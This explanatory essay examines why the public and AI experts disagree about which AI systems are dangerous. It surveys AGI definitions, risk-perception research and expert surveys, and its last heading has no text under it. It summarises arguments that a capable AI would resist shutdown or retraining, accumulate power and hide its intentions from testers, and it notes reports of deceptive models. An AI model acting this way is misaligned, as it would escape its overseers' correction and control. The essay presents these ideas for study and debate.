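# Why the public and experts disagree about which AI systems are dangerous

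## The dispute, and three views of where AI danger begins

The general public and the people who build artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about how dangerous it is. Their disagreement involves two questions that are easily confused: how much danger AI poses overall, and which AI systems pose it. The danger might come from the chatbots and coding tools already in use, from the slightly stronger versions that will replace them, or only from some future machine that thinks as well as a person does. One proposed explanation for the disagreement is that many people expect serious danger only from a "real" artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine able to do roughly the full range of human intellectual work, and regard everything short of it as a tool. A warning that this year's model is more dangerous than last year's would then mean little to them, because they would consider both safe.

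"The public" here means people without professional training in AI, whom researchers usually reach through national surveys. "AI experts" means people who research or build AI. Individual studies define both groups more broadly or more narrowly, and their results depend on these definitions.

The model described in *VulnLLM-R* (2025) shows how people can agree on every fact about a system and still disagree about whether it is dangerous. It is a language model with seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which is small by current standards. Its developers trained it only to read source code and find vulnerabilities, the flaws that let an attacker get into a program. On test sets in Python, C/C++ and Java, it did better than standard code-checking tools and large commercial models. When the developers connected it to software that let it work through whole projects,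 it found previously unknown flaws in actively maintained programs. Given its size and training, it is probably mediocre at most other things.

Three people could agree on every test score of an AI model that finds unknown software flaws but writes bad essays, and still disagree about whether it is dangerous. The first reserves the word for machines that could outwit humanity, and says no because this model has no plans of its own and could not resist its operators if it did. The second looks at particular abilities and says yes, because unknown flaws are what an intruder needs, however badly the model writes. The third wants to know who is running the model, since a maintainer would use it to fix the flaws and a criminal gang would use it to break into systems.

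People disagree partly because "dangerous" can refer to how probable a harm is, how severe it is, or whether the risk is acceptable given the benefits. It may be quite likely that someone will misuse a bug-finding model within a year, typically to steal a customer database. A takeover by a superhuman machine may be unlikely, but it would be about as severe as any harm could be. A person who marks "very risky" on a survey could be thinking of either. That answer measures perceived risk, which is how dangerous someone judges a thing to be. Acceptable risk is how much danger someone will tolerate for the sake of a benefit. It is a value judgment, so a forecast can't settle it. Two people who expect the same number of break-ins can still disagree about whether the faster repairs a bug-finding model allows are worth them.

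### AGI and the other terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The bug-finder isn't one, although it beats some large models at finding bugs. An incremental capability gain is an improvement from one model to the next, such as a few more points on a coding test, that crosses no widely recognised milestone. Much of the dispute is about whether a long run of such gains ever produces a different kind of system, and whether anyone should worry before it does.

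AGI is the milestone people name most often, but it has no agreed definition or test. Scientific American's 2024 article *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* collects several attempts to describe it. In 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted machines that could read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. A machine would pass the "coffee test", which people often credit to the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, if it could enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines AGI in its charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a scale that runs from "No AI" through "Emerging", "Competent", "Expert" and "Virtuoso" to "Superhuman", and grades systems only on what they can do, not how they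 do it.

ChatGPT at the time counted as "emerging AGI" on the DeepMind scale, because it matched or somewhat exceeded an unskilled person on a wide range of non-physical tasks. It failed the coffee test because it had no body, and it failed OpenAI's definition because it neither worked autonomously nor outperformed people at most paid work. A much stronger chatbot would rank higher on the DeepMind scale and come closer to meeting OpenAI's definition, but it would still fail the coffee test.

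The definitions have also changed. The early idea of AGI covered anything a human could do, including physical work, according to Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky*. When robotics fell behind, the field narrowed the definition to whatever a person could do at a computer, and later to the economically valuable part of that work. These changes lowered the standard while AI systems were improving. The economic version could become harder to meet in future, because as automation makes some tasks cheap, people shift to work that machines can't yet do, and that changes what counts as "most economically valuable work". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2024 that two people would probably not agree on the month or even the year in which AGI arrived.

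Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, call the result an "illusion of consensus", in which a familiar word makes people think they share a goal when they don't. They add that each definition reflects a judgment about which abilities are worth having. A simpler problem for judging danger is that none of these definitions refers to harm. The bug-finder fails Minsky's test, the coffee test and OpenAI's, yet it can find a way into working software. A robot that could make coffee in a stranger's kitchen would pass the coffee test but threaten hardly anyone.

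Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has studied the control of such systems for two decades, defines it in *The Problem* as AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, including economic, scientific and military ones. Malo Bourgon of MIRI told the podcast Clearer Thinking that there is no standard definition, and offered a system better at every cognitive task than any human, and probably than all humans combined. Those two thresholds are far apart, because a system that outperforms each person separately might still lose to eight billion people with armies and power stations.

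Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of humanity permanently losing control of its future. A system can be very harmful without posing an existential risk.

### Danger by kind

The best-known argument that danger begins with a new kind of system comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They are worried about superintelligence, and they think that if anyone builds it with anything like current methods, everyone will die. In a review, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Kraus (2025) points out that they are not worried about any AI system that existed when they wrote. MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction above 90 percent unless governments step in soon.

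MIRI argues that the danger follows from what makes AI useful. Companies want AI that can finish long, difficult tasks, and because the world is full of surprises, such a system has to keep pursuing the same result while working around whatever gets in the way. MIRI's example is the chess program Stockfish, which has no feelings about winning but replaces any plan its opponent spoils and never eases off. A system that acted in the world with the same persistence would treat people who interfere as obstacles. It would also treat attempts to switch it off or retrain it towards a different goal as obstacles, since either would leave its original goal unmet. It would tend to gather money, computing power and influence, because these help with almost any goal. None of this requires malice or a survival instinct. MIRI grants that all this may be only a nuisance while the AI is less intelligent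 than the people around it.

It would also be harmless if developers could pick the goal exactly. MIRI thinks they can't, because training adjusts a network until its behaviour looks right and leaves its inner workings largely opaque. MIRI compares this to evolution, which selected for reproduction and produced creatures with a taste for sugar and fat that served them well until junk food was invented. Kraus replies that evolution had no engineer who could pause the process, try clever test cases and make changes. That is a fair limit on the analogy, but testing helps only if it reveals what the developers need to know. Yudkowsky and Soares's central claim is about whether it can.

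*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* divides the future into Before, when an AI cannot kill everyone or fend off attempts to change its goals, and After, when it could. Developers have to get the system right Before, and their work has to hold After, in conditions they could never safely test. The book's online supplement, quoted at length in the discussion under Boaz Barak's *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, compares this to making a colleague, Bob, dictator of a country after watching him play mock dictator of a town. Bob's good conduct in the town is weak evidence of what he would do with an army, because the townspeople can still beat him up.

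Barak, who works on alignment (the effort to make AI systems act as people intend), thinks the picture is far too binary. Abilities have so far grown continuously, if fast, and different skills pass the human level at different times, so there is no single moment when AI becomes superhuman. In hacking, for instance, a model might match a top expert, then a top team, then a leading state's hackers, with defenders using AI throughout. Barak therefore expects increasingly large failures long before any that could end the world. If it does go wrong, people will have had many chances to prevent it and missed them all. Yudkowsky and Soares answer the point about uneven skills on the book's website, in *Doesn't intelligence consist of multiple skills?* They argue that if one sibling is better at one thing and the other at two thousand, it is a little silly to insist they are equals.

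One commenter on Barak's post argues that gradual growth in ability changes nothing, because at some point a failure will kill people instead of teaching them something. So danger by kind doesn't strictly require a sudden jump in ability, only a sharp change in the consequences of a mistake. Kraus still suspects that the argument tacitly assumes a jump, and it is weaker without one, because the last safe test would then closely resemble the first unsafe case. The remaining disagreement is mostly about concealment. Barak finds it very unlikely that generation after generation of models would hide bad intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at everything else. Some commenters expect that a model clever enough to be a threat would also be clever enough to wait before acting on its intentions.

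*What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, a chapter of the essay *Keep The Future Human*, also treats dangerous AI as different in kind, but it draws the line at full AGI rather than superintelligence. It describes full AGI as "adding a new species of intelligence to Earth".

### Danger by degree

Others think the search for a line is a distraction. Transformer's *AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous* argues that a malicious expert who wants a new bioweapon needs a model that is good at biology, and gains nothing if it is also good at everything else. The same goes for large cyberattacks, or for helping an amateur build a dirty bomb. So far, AI systems have been far above human level at some tasks and well below it at others. If that continues, the article expects the first society-scale risks to come from systems "superhuman in one dangerous area and mediocre everywhere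 else". The bug-finder is a small example of such a system.

Behind this is an argument that "human-level" covers many different skills, which AI has no reason to acquire all at once. The first chess programs to beat grandmasters probably had worse intuition for the game than their opponents, but they searched enough moves to win anyway. Go programs strong enough to defeat the best professionals had weaknesses that intermediate players could exploit once they knew of them. An AI can therefore reach a result without the abilities a human would need for it, and a missing ability is reassuring only if the harm depends on it. An AI doesn't need a sense of humour to break into a bank's computers, for example. Speeding up AI research, displacing office workers and attacking a power grid each require different skills, and a model could have the skills for one years before it has those for another.

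On this view, an incremental gain can matter a great deal if it is in a dangerous capability. Anthropic followed similar reasoning with Claude Mythos Preview, a model with a strong ability to find unknown software flaws. Without needing to decide whether the model was AGI, the company released it first to a limited group of industry partners and open-source developers, so that they could start securing important systems before similar models became widely available.

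The security company AISLE, in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, then reported that small, cheap models could do much of the same analysis. All eight models it tested detected the FreeBSD operating system flaw that had been used to showcase Mythos, including one with only 3.6 billion active parameters. AISLE has a competing system to promote, and it tested for flaws that Mythos had already found, so the results don't show that the small models would have found them unaided. Still, the rankings changed completely from one security task to the next, which supports the claim that dangerous skill doesn't require generality. It also suggests that looking for the biggest models is an unreliable way to find the dangerous ones, which is relevant to laws that set thresholds by the amount of computation used in training.

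A drawback of treating danger as a matter of degree is that if every gain adds a little danger, nothing in the technology marks the point at which to act, so people have to choose one. The view also fits some harms better than others. Transformer concedes that loss of control depends on AGI, so it treats the danger from weapons as a matter of degree but the danger of takeover as a difference in kind. Barak treats takeover as a matter of degree too, dividing it into separate abilities and tendencies that people can measure as each one grows.

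### Danger by use

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject the premise that danger is a property of the model. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed nearly everything but which people still controlled. They accept that AI's capabilities are likely to increase indefinitely, but they dispute that capability alone makes AI dangerous.

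Narayanan and Kapoor's central distinction is between capability and power, which is the ability to change one's surroundings. In their account, humans lose control only if capability turns into power and that power then escapes human direction. People who fear superintelligence tend to give up on preventing the first step and try to make an all-powerful system benevolent. Narayanan and Kapoor would focus on preventing it. Organisations decide how much power a system gets, and they normally extend it only after the system has proved reliable at something less important. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as fast as possible ran red lights and robbed the shop, the organisation using it would quickly take it out of service for repair. The robot would never get the chance to turn the planet into paperclips, as the AI does in the well-known thought experiment.

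They make a separate argument about deliberate misuse. An attacker who wants to trick an employee into revealing a password might ask a model to summarise public profiles and then to write a persuasive email. Neither request is malicious in itself, and the model has no information showing whether the email is for marketing or fraud. The harm comes from combining the results, which only the attacker does. They would therefore put the main defences outside the model, in email filters, browser protections and staff training. They call superintelligence, as people usually conceive it, incoherent. They class catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI works against its makers' intentions on a vast scale, as a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and research could show whether it is. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 percent chance of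 hitting the Earth in 2032, until better measurements settled the question.

Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that a deceptive system passes the early tests and gets the power by passing them. Narayanan and Kapoor know that leading models have already shown some deceptive behaviour, but they treat it as an engineering problem that AI also helps to detect. Their case is strongest where an institution with reason to be careful controls how the model is used. It is weaker where nobody has to approve anything. They acknowledge this in a later essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, which points out that an attacker doesn't have to wait while organisations slowly adopt new tools.

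In that essay, Narayanan and Kapoor write that automated tools have been "superhuman" at finding vulnerabilities for years, and that anyone could download them. Defenders had better access to their own systems than intruders did, and the tools ended up mainly protecting software. They expect language models to go the same way if governments invest in resilience, the capacity to withstand attacks and recover from them. They still expect some harm along the way. In the internet's early years, fifteen-year-olds brought down leading shopping sites, and today schools, hospitals and power grids are badly defended. So even on this view the bug-finder is dangerous. A software company with a security team will probably end up safer, but a rural hospital that can't install the repairs may not.

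Narayanan and Kapoor later explained in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that "normal" doesn't mean trivial. They leave military AI out of their analysis. They expect extremely serious harm from mass surveillance, job losses and concentrated power, and they rank these above the catastrophes that concern Yudkowsky and Soares. Some writers call the slow build-up of such harms "accumulative" existential risk, as opposed to the "decisive" kind in which a machine takes over. Narayanan and Kapoor think these harms probably won't be existential.

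### What the "real AGI" explanation has to show

Yudkowsky, Soares, Barak, Narayanan and Kapoor all study AI for a living, and they disagree about where the danger begins. The claim that lay people see AI danger as a difference in kind, while experts see it as a difference in degree, is therefore a hypothesis. It could be true on average, depending on how many experts hold each view and what ordinary people mean by AGI.

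People who think dangerous AI will be a different kind of system can still worry about today's models, though the formula assumes they won't. Yudkowsky and Soares are the clearest example. They compare AI development to climbing a ladder in the dark. Each rung brings a bigger reward, but the last one explodes and kills everyone, and nobody can see which rung that is. Anyone who believes this has every reason to care about the next rung, and Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to halt AI development now. MIRI also warns against taking comfort if the first models that try to deceive their testers do it clumsily, since models improve. Seeing a line between tools and "real AGI" is therefore not enough to make people dismiss warnings about each new model. They must also believe that the line is a long way off, or that everyone will notice when it gets close.

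## What research on risk perception predicts

Much of the psychological research on why the public and experts disagree about dangerous technologies grew out of the argument over nuclear power in the 1970s, when many engineers considered reactors safe and much of the public did not. This research produced several explanations that compete with the "real AGI" hypothesis. Most of them could account for a disagreement about AI even if nobody distinguished between tools and AGI.

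### The psychometric model

In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr tried to infer which risks society accepts by looking at the risks it already runs. He concluded that people tolerate about a thousand times more danger when they choose it themselves. In *How safe is safe enough?*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) instead asked people directly which risks they accept. Their approach became known as the psychometric model.

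The participants were members of the Oregon League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, and their husbands. Each person considered 30 activities and technologies, including bicycles, vaccinations, handguns and nuclear power. Some ranked them by the risk of dying, gave the least risky a 10 and scored the others in proportion, so a score of 200 meant twenty times as risky as the lowest. Others did the same for benefits to society. Everyone then judged whether the current risk of each activity or technology was acceptable and, if not, how many times safer it would have to be.

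Finally, they rated every hazard on nine seven-point scales. Five covered whether people take the risk voluntarily, whether death comes at once or later, how well the people exposed understand the risk, how well science understands it, and how far skill can avert it. The other four covered whether the risk is new, whether it kills people singly or in large numbers, whether people can think about it calmly or dread it, and how likely an accident is to be fatal.

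Many of these ratings rise and fall together. Hazards that seem new, for example, also tend to seem poorly understood. Factor analysis uses such overlaps to replace the nine scales with a few underlying dimensions. With two dimensions, U and D, it approximates each average rating, measured from that scale's mean, as:

rating ≈ (a × U) + (b × D)

U and D are the hazard's positions on the two dimensions. The weights a and b are the scale's loadings, which measure how closely it follows each dimension. *What makes risk acceptable?* (Fox-Glassman and Weber, 2016) reprints the 1978 loadings. The scale for scientific knowledge had a loading of 0.88 on the first dimension, and the scale for fatal consequences had a loading of 0.91 on the second. The square of a loading is the share of a scale's variation that the dimension captures, so the first dimension captured 77 percent of the variation in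 the scientific knowledge scale, and the second captured 83 percent of the variation in the fatal consequences scale. Together the two dimensions captured about 80 percent of the variation in the average ratings.

Researchers now call the first dimension "unknown risk" and the second "dread risk". The two weren't clearly separated at first, since the 1978 dread scale loaded about equally on both. *Risk Perception in Poland* describes a later American study of 90 hazards and 18 scales that found the same two dimensions, but with dread risk explaining more than unknown risk. Slovic's *Perception of risk* (1987) presented this kind of research as a way for policymakers to anticipate how the public will respond to a hazard.

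Nuclear power scored at or near the bad end of every scale. In *Rating the Risks*, the same team reported that people saw its dangers as involuntary, delayed, unknown, uncontrollable, unfamiliar, catastrophic, dreaded and fatal. X-rays also involve radiation, but people found them more familiar and dreaded them less. Lay people also disagreed among themselves. League members and students ranked nuclear power the riskiest of the 30 hazards, while members of the Active Club, a service organisation for business and professional people, ranked it eighth.

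Most of the fear was about a possible disaster. When the team asked about deaths in an exceptionally bad year, almost 40 percent of respondents gave answers that implied more than 10,000 deaths from nuclear power, and over a quarter implied at least 100,000. The Reactor Safety Study, a technical assessment from the same period, had estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths, and that the odds against it happening in the next year were about two million to one. That works out to an expected toll from that accident of less than 0.002 deaths a year.

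Experts seem to have judged risk roughly by annual deaths. *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk* (Wright, Bolger and Rowe, 2009) reports that experts' risk ratings correlated with annual deaths at 0.92, compared with 0.50 to 0.62 for the three lay groups. The experts gave nuclear power and the other hazards much the same scores for dread and control as lay people did, but those scores were unrelated to the experts' risk ratings. So part of the disagreement was about what "risky" means. Someone can consider 3,300 deaths in one afternoon worse than 3,300 spread over a decade while knowing that the totals are equal.

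Fox-Glassman and Weber repeated the study online in 2013, with 75 Americans in the final sample. The ranking of the hazards by risk had changed little in 35 years. Nuclear power was still among the most dreaded, but it had fallen to tenth on the unknown dimension, where it had once stood far apart from nearly everything else. People tended to rate hazards as riskier the more they dreaded them, but as less risky the more unknown they were. Handguns and smoking, for example, are well understood, and people rated both as very dangerous. For this set of hazards, the usual summary that people fear whatever is dreaded and unknown is therefore right only about dread.

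The replication also found that the things people consider riskiest aren't always the ones they most want made safer. Participants rated handguns the riskiest, yet on average they judged the current level of risk from handguns about acceptable. They rated motor vehicles less risky but wanted them to be several times safer.

In the psychometric model, people rate named hazards, so "chatbots" and "superintelligence" would be separate items. People use chatbots voluntarily and have grown used to them, while a superintelligence sounds uncontrollable and catastrophic, so the model predicts much more concern about superintelligence. A slightly better chatbot would not be a separate item and would probably get the same score as the old one. People would therefore appear to draw a line at "real AGI", but dread would explain the difference in their ratings. If two systems seemed equally dreadful,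 calling one of them AGI should not make people more concerned about it.

### How much the model explains

Lennart Sjöberg, the model's most persistent critic, thinks its success comes largely from the way researchers analyse the data. They usually average everyone's answers for each hazard and then compare the averages. Suppose nearly everybody gives nuclear power higher scores than bicycles for both dread and risk. The averages for dread and risk will rise together even if the people who dread nuclear power most aren't the ones who consider it riskiest. *A Discussion of the Limitations of the Psychometric and Cultural Theory Approaches* calls the resulting explanatory power a "statistical illusion" and says the model really explains about 20 percent of the variance in perceived risk.

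That is a serious objection if the aim is to explain who worries. It matters less for explaining which hazards worry people on average, which is mostly what the "real AGI" hypothesis is about. *Participant-focused analysis* (2008) also weakens the objection somewhat, because its results suggest that the model's factors explain differences between individuals better than researchers had thought. The alternative model in *A Discussion of the Limitations* explained well over 60 percent of the variance in the perceived risk of nuclear waste, but one of its predictors was people's attitude to nuclear power. Disliking nuclear power is so similar to thinking its waste is dangerous that the figure is less impressive than it looks.

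Sjöberg (2006), in *Myths of the Psychometric Paradigm and how they can misinform risk communication*, adds that novelty has little effect on perceived risk and that researchers have measured dread badly. Sjöberg also disputes the common view that experts judge risk objectively, arguing that they see most risks much as the public does but judge a risk to be drastically smaller when they are responsible for managing it. This predicts that people who build AI systems will see them as less dangerous than equally knowledgeable people who don't.

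### Whether experts judge risk more accurately

Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Differences in Expert and Lay Judgments of Risk*, reviewed the nine studies that compared experts with the public and found little evidence that experts were more accurate, or even that they judged risk differently. According to Wright and colleagues, the accepted view that experts are more accurate rested on a single study with just 15 experts, the source of the 0.92 correlation. Nobody had told the lay participants that death rates were the standard, and the same experts had to judge spray cans, mountain climbing and nuclear power, though no one person could know all of these well. The experts also rated 26 of the 30 hazards as riskier than any of the lay groups did.

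Wright and colleagues argue that experts become accurate when their task resembles their daily work and they soon find out whether they were right. Weather forecasters meet both conditions, and when they put the chance of rain at 70 percent, it rains about 70 percent of the time. Life insurance underwriters may wait twenty years to learn that they misjudged a customer. In a test on causes of death, underwriters were no better than students at estimating frequencies directly, although they were better at comparing one cause with another.

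Thomson, Önkal and colleagues (2004), in *Aviation Risk Perception*, found a clearer advantage for experts. They compared 36 experienced Turkish army helicopter pilots with 28 trainees of the same sex and educational background. The experienced pilots' ratings of 13 kinds of incident corresponded more closely to how often each happened. Helicopter accidents are rare, but a committee investigates each one and sends its report to every unit, so pilots can learn from accidents they weren't in.

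AI researchers get quick feedback on some of their judgments but not on others. They can find out within hours whether a model can break into a test network, so their judgments about its current abilities should be fairly good. No one has ever had feedback on an estimate of the risk of human extinction. An AI researcher may have better arguments about that risk than a lay person, but the research on expertise gives no reason to assume that the researcher's estimate is accurate.

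### Knowledge, feelings and trust

Many studies of other technologies have found that information alone does little to change people's minds. This counts against the simplest explanation for the disagreement about AI, the deficit model, in which lay people fear a technology because they don't understand it and explaining it will calm them. If the model is right, people who know more about AI should worry less. The model also works only if experts agree on a reassuring answer, and AI experts don't.

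This is hard to test because experts differ from the public in more than knowledge. Thomson and colleagues describe a study of the millennium bug in which 93 percent of the computer experts were men, compared with 63 percent of the lay group, and the experts were younger and much better educated. Sex and education are also related to risk judgments, so a simple comparison of AI researchers with a national sample would mix their effects with those of knowledge.

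People may also judge risk by how they feel about something. The riskier something seems, the less beneficial people often think it is, even though risky activities that survive tend to have large benefits, since society would otherwise ban them. Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000), in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, suggest that people derive both judgments from a general good or bad feeling, a shortcut known as the affect heuristic.

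In one study, 54 psychology students rated 23 hazards for risk and benefit, and about half of them had only 5.2 seconds per rating. The average correlation between risk and benefit was −0.37 under time pressure, compared with −0.12 for students with no time limit. For alcohol, the correlation was −0.71 under time pressure and 0.07 without it. This fits the idea that people rely more on feelings when they have no time to weigh the pros and cons, although the effect was only borderline significant when the researchers calculated a separate correlation for each student.

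Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated an earlier experiment that tested whether reading about a technology's risks changes how beneficial people think it is, and whether reading about its benefits changes how risky they think it is. They used texts about nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives, with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain. Reading that a technology was riskier made people think it less beneficial. Reading that its benefits were large made it seem safer, but reading that they were small didn't make it seem riskier. Efendic and colleagues point out that the experiment doesn't show that feelings cause this link, because more deliberate reasoning could produce it too.

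Fox-Glassman and Weber found no relationship between average ratings of risk and benefit across their 30 hazards. That may be because different people rated risk and benefit, whereas Finucane and colleagues asked each student to rate both.

If the affect heuristic applies to AI, it could explain the public's indifference to incremental gains in AI capability better than any belief about AGI does. A model that writes better code is more useful to both its users and criminals. Users notice the benefit to themselves every day, so they may come to think the model is safer even as it becomes more capable of harm.

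A different explanation is trust. Few people can inspect a reactor or a language model, so they may judge the organisation that runs it instead. Concern should then rise when a company they distrust takes over a system, even if the system stays the same. Sjöberg finds that this kind of trust matters only marginally and that confidence in the science matters much more. If that is right, people should worry more when they hear that developers can't explain why a model behaves as it does than when the model changes owner.

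Cultural theory, which the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky developed, traces people's fears to their ideas about how society should work. An egalitarian might see AI mainly as a way for a few firms to gain power, while an individualist might worry more about the government restricting it. So two people could know the same facts and still disagree. *A Discussion of the Limitations* reports that the theory explains only about 5 percent of the variance in perceived risk, so values of this kind are unlikely to explain most of the disagreement about AI.

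### Seeing a mind in the machine

People readily attribute minds to things that talk or seem to pursue goals. Psychologists who study mind perception distinguish two parts of a perceived mind: agency, the apparent capacity to plan and act, and experience, the apparent capacity to feel. A system with a lot of apparent agency could seem dangerous because people imagine it might turn against them.

This explanation is the closest to the "real AGI" hypothesis, since many people may imagine AGI as a tool that has become a being with a mind. But a voice or a name can give the impression of a mind, as can real ability. The theory therefore predicts that a charming chatbot could frighten people more than a silent program that finds flaws in banking software. It also allows for concern to rise gradually and to be about systems that exist today.

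### Fast growth and distant events

People tend to project exponential growth in nearly a straight line, an error called exponential growth bias. If a quantity doubles every year and has gone from 1 to 2 to 4, someone who keeps adding the latest increase of 2 will expect 14 after five more years, but it will reach 128. Someone who makes this mistake about AI could accept that danger grows with ability and still see little reason to hurry. If the bias affects views of AI, people should forecast too little progress, and showing them where the trend leads should raise their concern. Experts can make the same mistake, so the bias explains a public-expert gap only if working with AI helps to correct it.

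Construal level theory, developed by the psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman, holds that people think in general terms about events that are distant in time, space or likelihood, and in detail about near ones. People thinking about AI danger in 2060 may picture "machines taking over", while people thinking about next month may picture a fake phone call from a relative. The theory makes a firmer prediction about how people describe the danger than about how much they worry.

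The "real AGI" boundary may also come partly from how far off people think AGI is. They may put future AI in a separate category because they picture it without details. In that case, the boundary should fade if they come to believe the same system will arrive next year.

### Predictions about AI

The "real AGI" hypothesis predicts that public concern will stay nearly flat while models improve, then jump when people believe that a system is AGI. If people instead see danger as a matter of degree, concern should rise with each gain in a dangerous ability.

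| Explanation | Prediction about AI | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Psychometric model | Concern about each kind of AI follows how much people dread it | Kinds of AI that people dread equally get very different risk ratings |
| Deficit model | Better-informed people worry less | Knowledge makes no difference, or raises concern |
| Affect heuristic | People who find an AI system useful consider it safer | The same people rate it as both very useful and very risky |
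| Responsibility for the risk | People who build AI see less danger than equally expert outsiders | Builders and outsiders give similar ratings |
| Trust | The same system causes more concern when people distrust its owner or doubt the science | Neither kind of trust affects concern |
| Cultural values | People with equal knowledge disagree along the lines of their values | Values add nothing once researchers account for knowledge |
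| Mind perception | Concern follows apparent intentions more than tested ability | Humanlike behaviour makes no difference |
| Exponential growth bias | Concern rises when people see where a growth trend leads | People already forecast well, or better forecasts leave concern unchanged |
| Construal level theory | People describe distant AI dangers more abstractly than near ones | Changing the date doesn't change the description |
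| "Real AGI" hypothesis | Concern jumps at the AGI label and barely moves below it | Concern climbs steadily with ability, and the label adds nothing |

A survey that finds more fear of AGI than of chatbots can't distinguish between most of these explanations, because AGI also sounds more dreadful, more like a mind and further away, and nobody yet finds it useful. For a better test, researchers could describe the same abilities to two groups and use the word "AGI" with only one. They would also need to ask how much of a mind people see in the system, because the word itself might make them imagine one.

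## Surveys that put the same questions to the public and to experts

Several research teams have asked AI experts and members of the public similar questions about AI. None ran the test that would isolate the effect of the word "AGI", but their results show where the disagreement over AI's overall risk comes from. There is some evidence that experts expect different things to happen, that they see more benefit in the same developments, and that they give the same risks less weight when judging AI. The difference over benefits is the largest, and it appears in every survey.

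### Who answered

*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) makes the most detailed comparison. It uses the psychometric model that Fischhoff and colleagues had applied to bicycles and nuclear power. A survey company recruited the public sample in Germany, and 1,100 people remained after the team removed incomplete and careless responses. The 119 experts were academic AI researchers, whom the team found through its own contacts and by emailing recent authors and conference speakers. Most were from Germany. Half had five years' experience or less, and 11 said they had only basic knowledge of AI.

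Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares a national sample of 5,410 American adults with 1,013 experts. Pew counted people as experts if they lived in the United States, worked on or studied AI, and had presented or published at one of 21 AI conferences in 2023 or 2024. Some of those conferences were about ethics, business or government policy, and 40 percent of the experts were students.

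*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports on a survey of 4,260 researchers in 92 countries, which a team at University College London (UCL) ran in June and July 2024. The team wrote to people who had recently published AI papers. To compare their answers with the public's, it reused questions from 2023 British surveys instead of surveying the public itself.

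The oldest of the expert surveys is from spring 2022, before ChatGPT. Bao (2022), in *Scientists’ Perspectives on the Social Impacts and Regulations of Artificial Intelligence*, questioned about 2,200 scientists at American institutions who had published on AI. The dissertation compares them with the American public, using the method that Bao, Krause and colleagues had applied to a national survey of 2,700 people in *Whose AI?*

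None of the expert samples is representative. About 12 percent of the people on Pew's list answered, as did about 8 percent of those whom Bao and the UCL team contacted. Researchers who answered may be more worried or more enthusiastic than their colleagues, and there is no good way to tell which. Most of the experts work at universities, including 66 percent of Pew's and 77 percent of UCL's. The experts in these surveys are therefore usually academics or students, and few are likely to have helped build a frontier model.

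### How much risk each group sees

Brauner and colleagues wrote 71 short scenarios, each starting "In 10 years, AI", with endings that ranged from "is humorous" to "destroys humanity". Each participant rated 15 of them, chosen at random, on how likely the development was, how risky it would be for the participant personally, how harmful for society, how useful, and how positive or negative overall. People gave such similar answers about personal and social risk that the team left social risk out of the analysis, so its risk figures are for personal risk.

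The team converted the answers from a six-point scale to one running from −100 to +100. The average risk rating was 34.7 for the public and 19.3 for the experts, so both groups considered the typical scenario somewhat risky. One step on the original scale equals 40 points on the new one, so the two averages differ by less than half a step. Brauner and colleagues describe the differences between the groups as statistically significant but generally small.

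Pew found a clearer difference when it asked about harm in general. Among the public, 35 percent thought it extremely or very likely that AI would cause major harm to humans in the next 20 years, compared with 20 percent of experts. Only 18 percent of the public called it unlikely, against 46 percent of experts.

When Pew asked about particular problems, the difference often disappeared. In each group, 55 percent were extremely or very concerned about biased decisions by AI. Experts were slightly more concerned than the public about people getting inaccurate information from AI (70 percent against 66 percent), and more of them expected it to harm elections (61 percent against 50 percent). The public was much more concerned about job losses (56 percent against 25 percent) and about people losing connection with one another (57 percent against 37 percent).

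The UCL results are similar. When researchers and the British public picked possible harms from a list, both groups' top three were disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. The public's fourth choice was worse customer service, and the researchers' was less social interaction. The scientists in Bao's survey saw about as much risk in AI as the public did.

The UCL team also asked researchers an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" About 3 percent named existential risk. Malicious use came first at 11 percent, followed by careless or inappropriate use at 10 percent, misinformation at 9 percent and jobs at 7 percent. O'Donovan and colleagues think existential risk gets more attention in the media and in policy than these answers warrant. They also read the answers as a sign that most researchers see AI as what Narayanan and Kapoor call "normal technology".

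The 3 percent figure comes from a question that measures which worry comes first to mind, so a researcher could put the chance of human extinction at 5 percent and still write "jobs". Some people who worry about losing control of AI may be counted in other categories, such as "alignment and control", which accounted for another 4 percent of answers. Because nobody asked the public the open question, the figure can't show that lay people worry about extinction more than researchers do.

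One result of the UCL survey bears on the "real AGI" hypothesis. Among researchers who considered AGI inevitable, 5 percent named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1 percent of those who didn't. The latter group was more likely to name hype (10 percent against 2 percent). Expecting AGI was therefore associated with worrying about catastrophe, but this pattern is among researchers, who, under the hypothesis, usually see danger as a matter of degree.

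### What each group expects to happen

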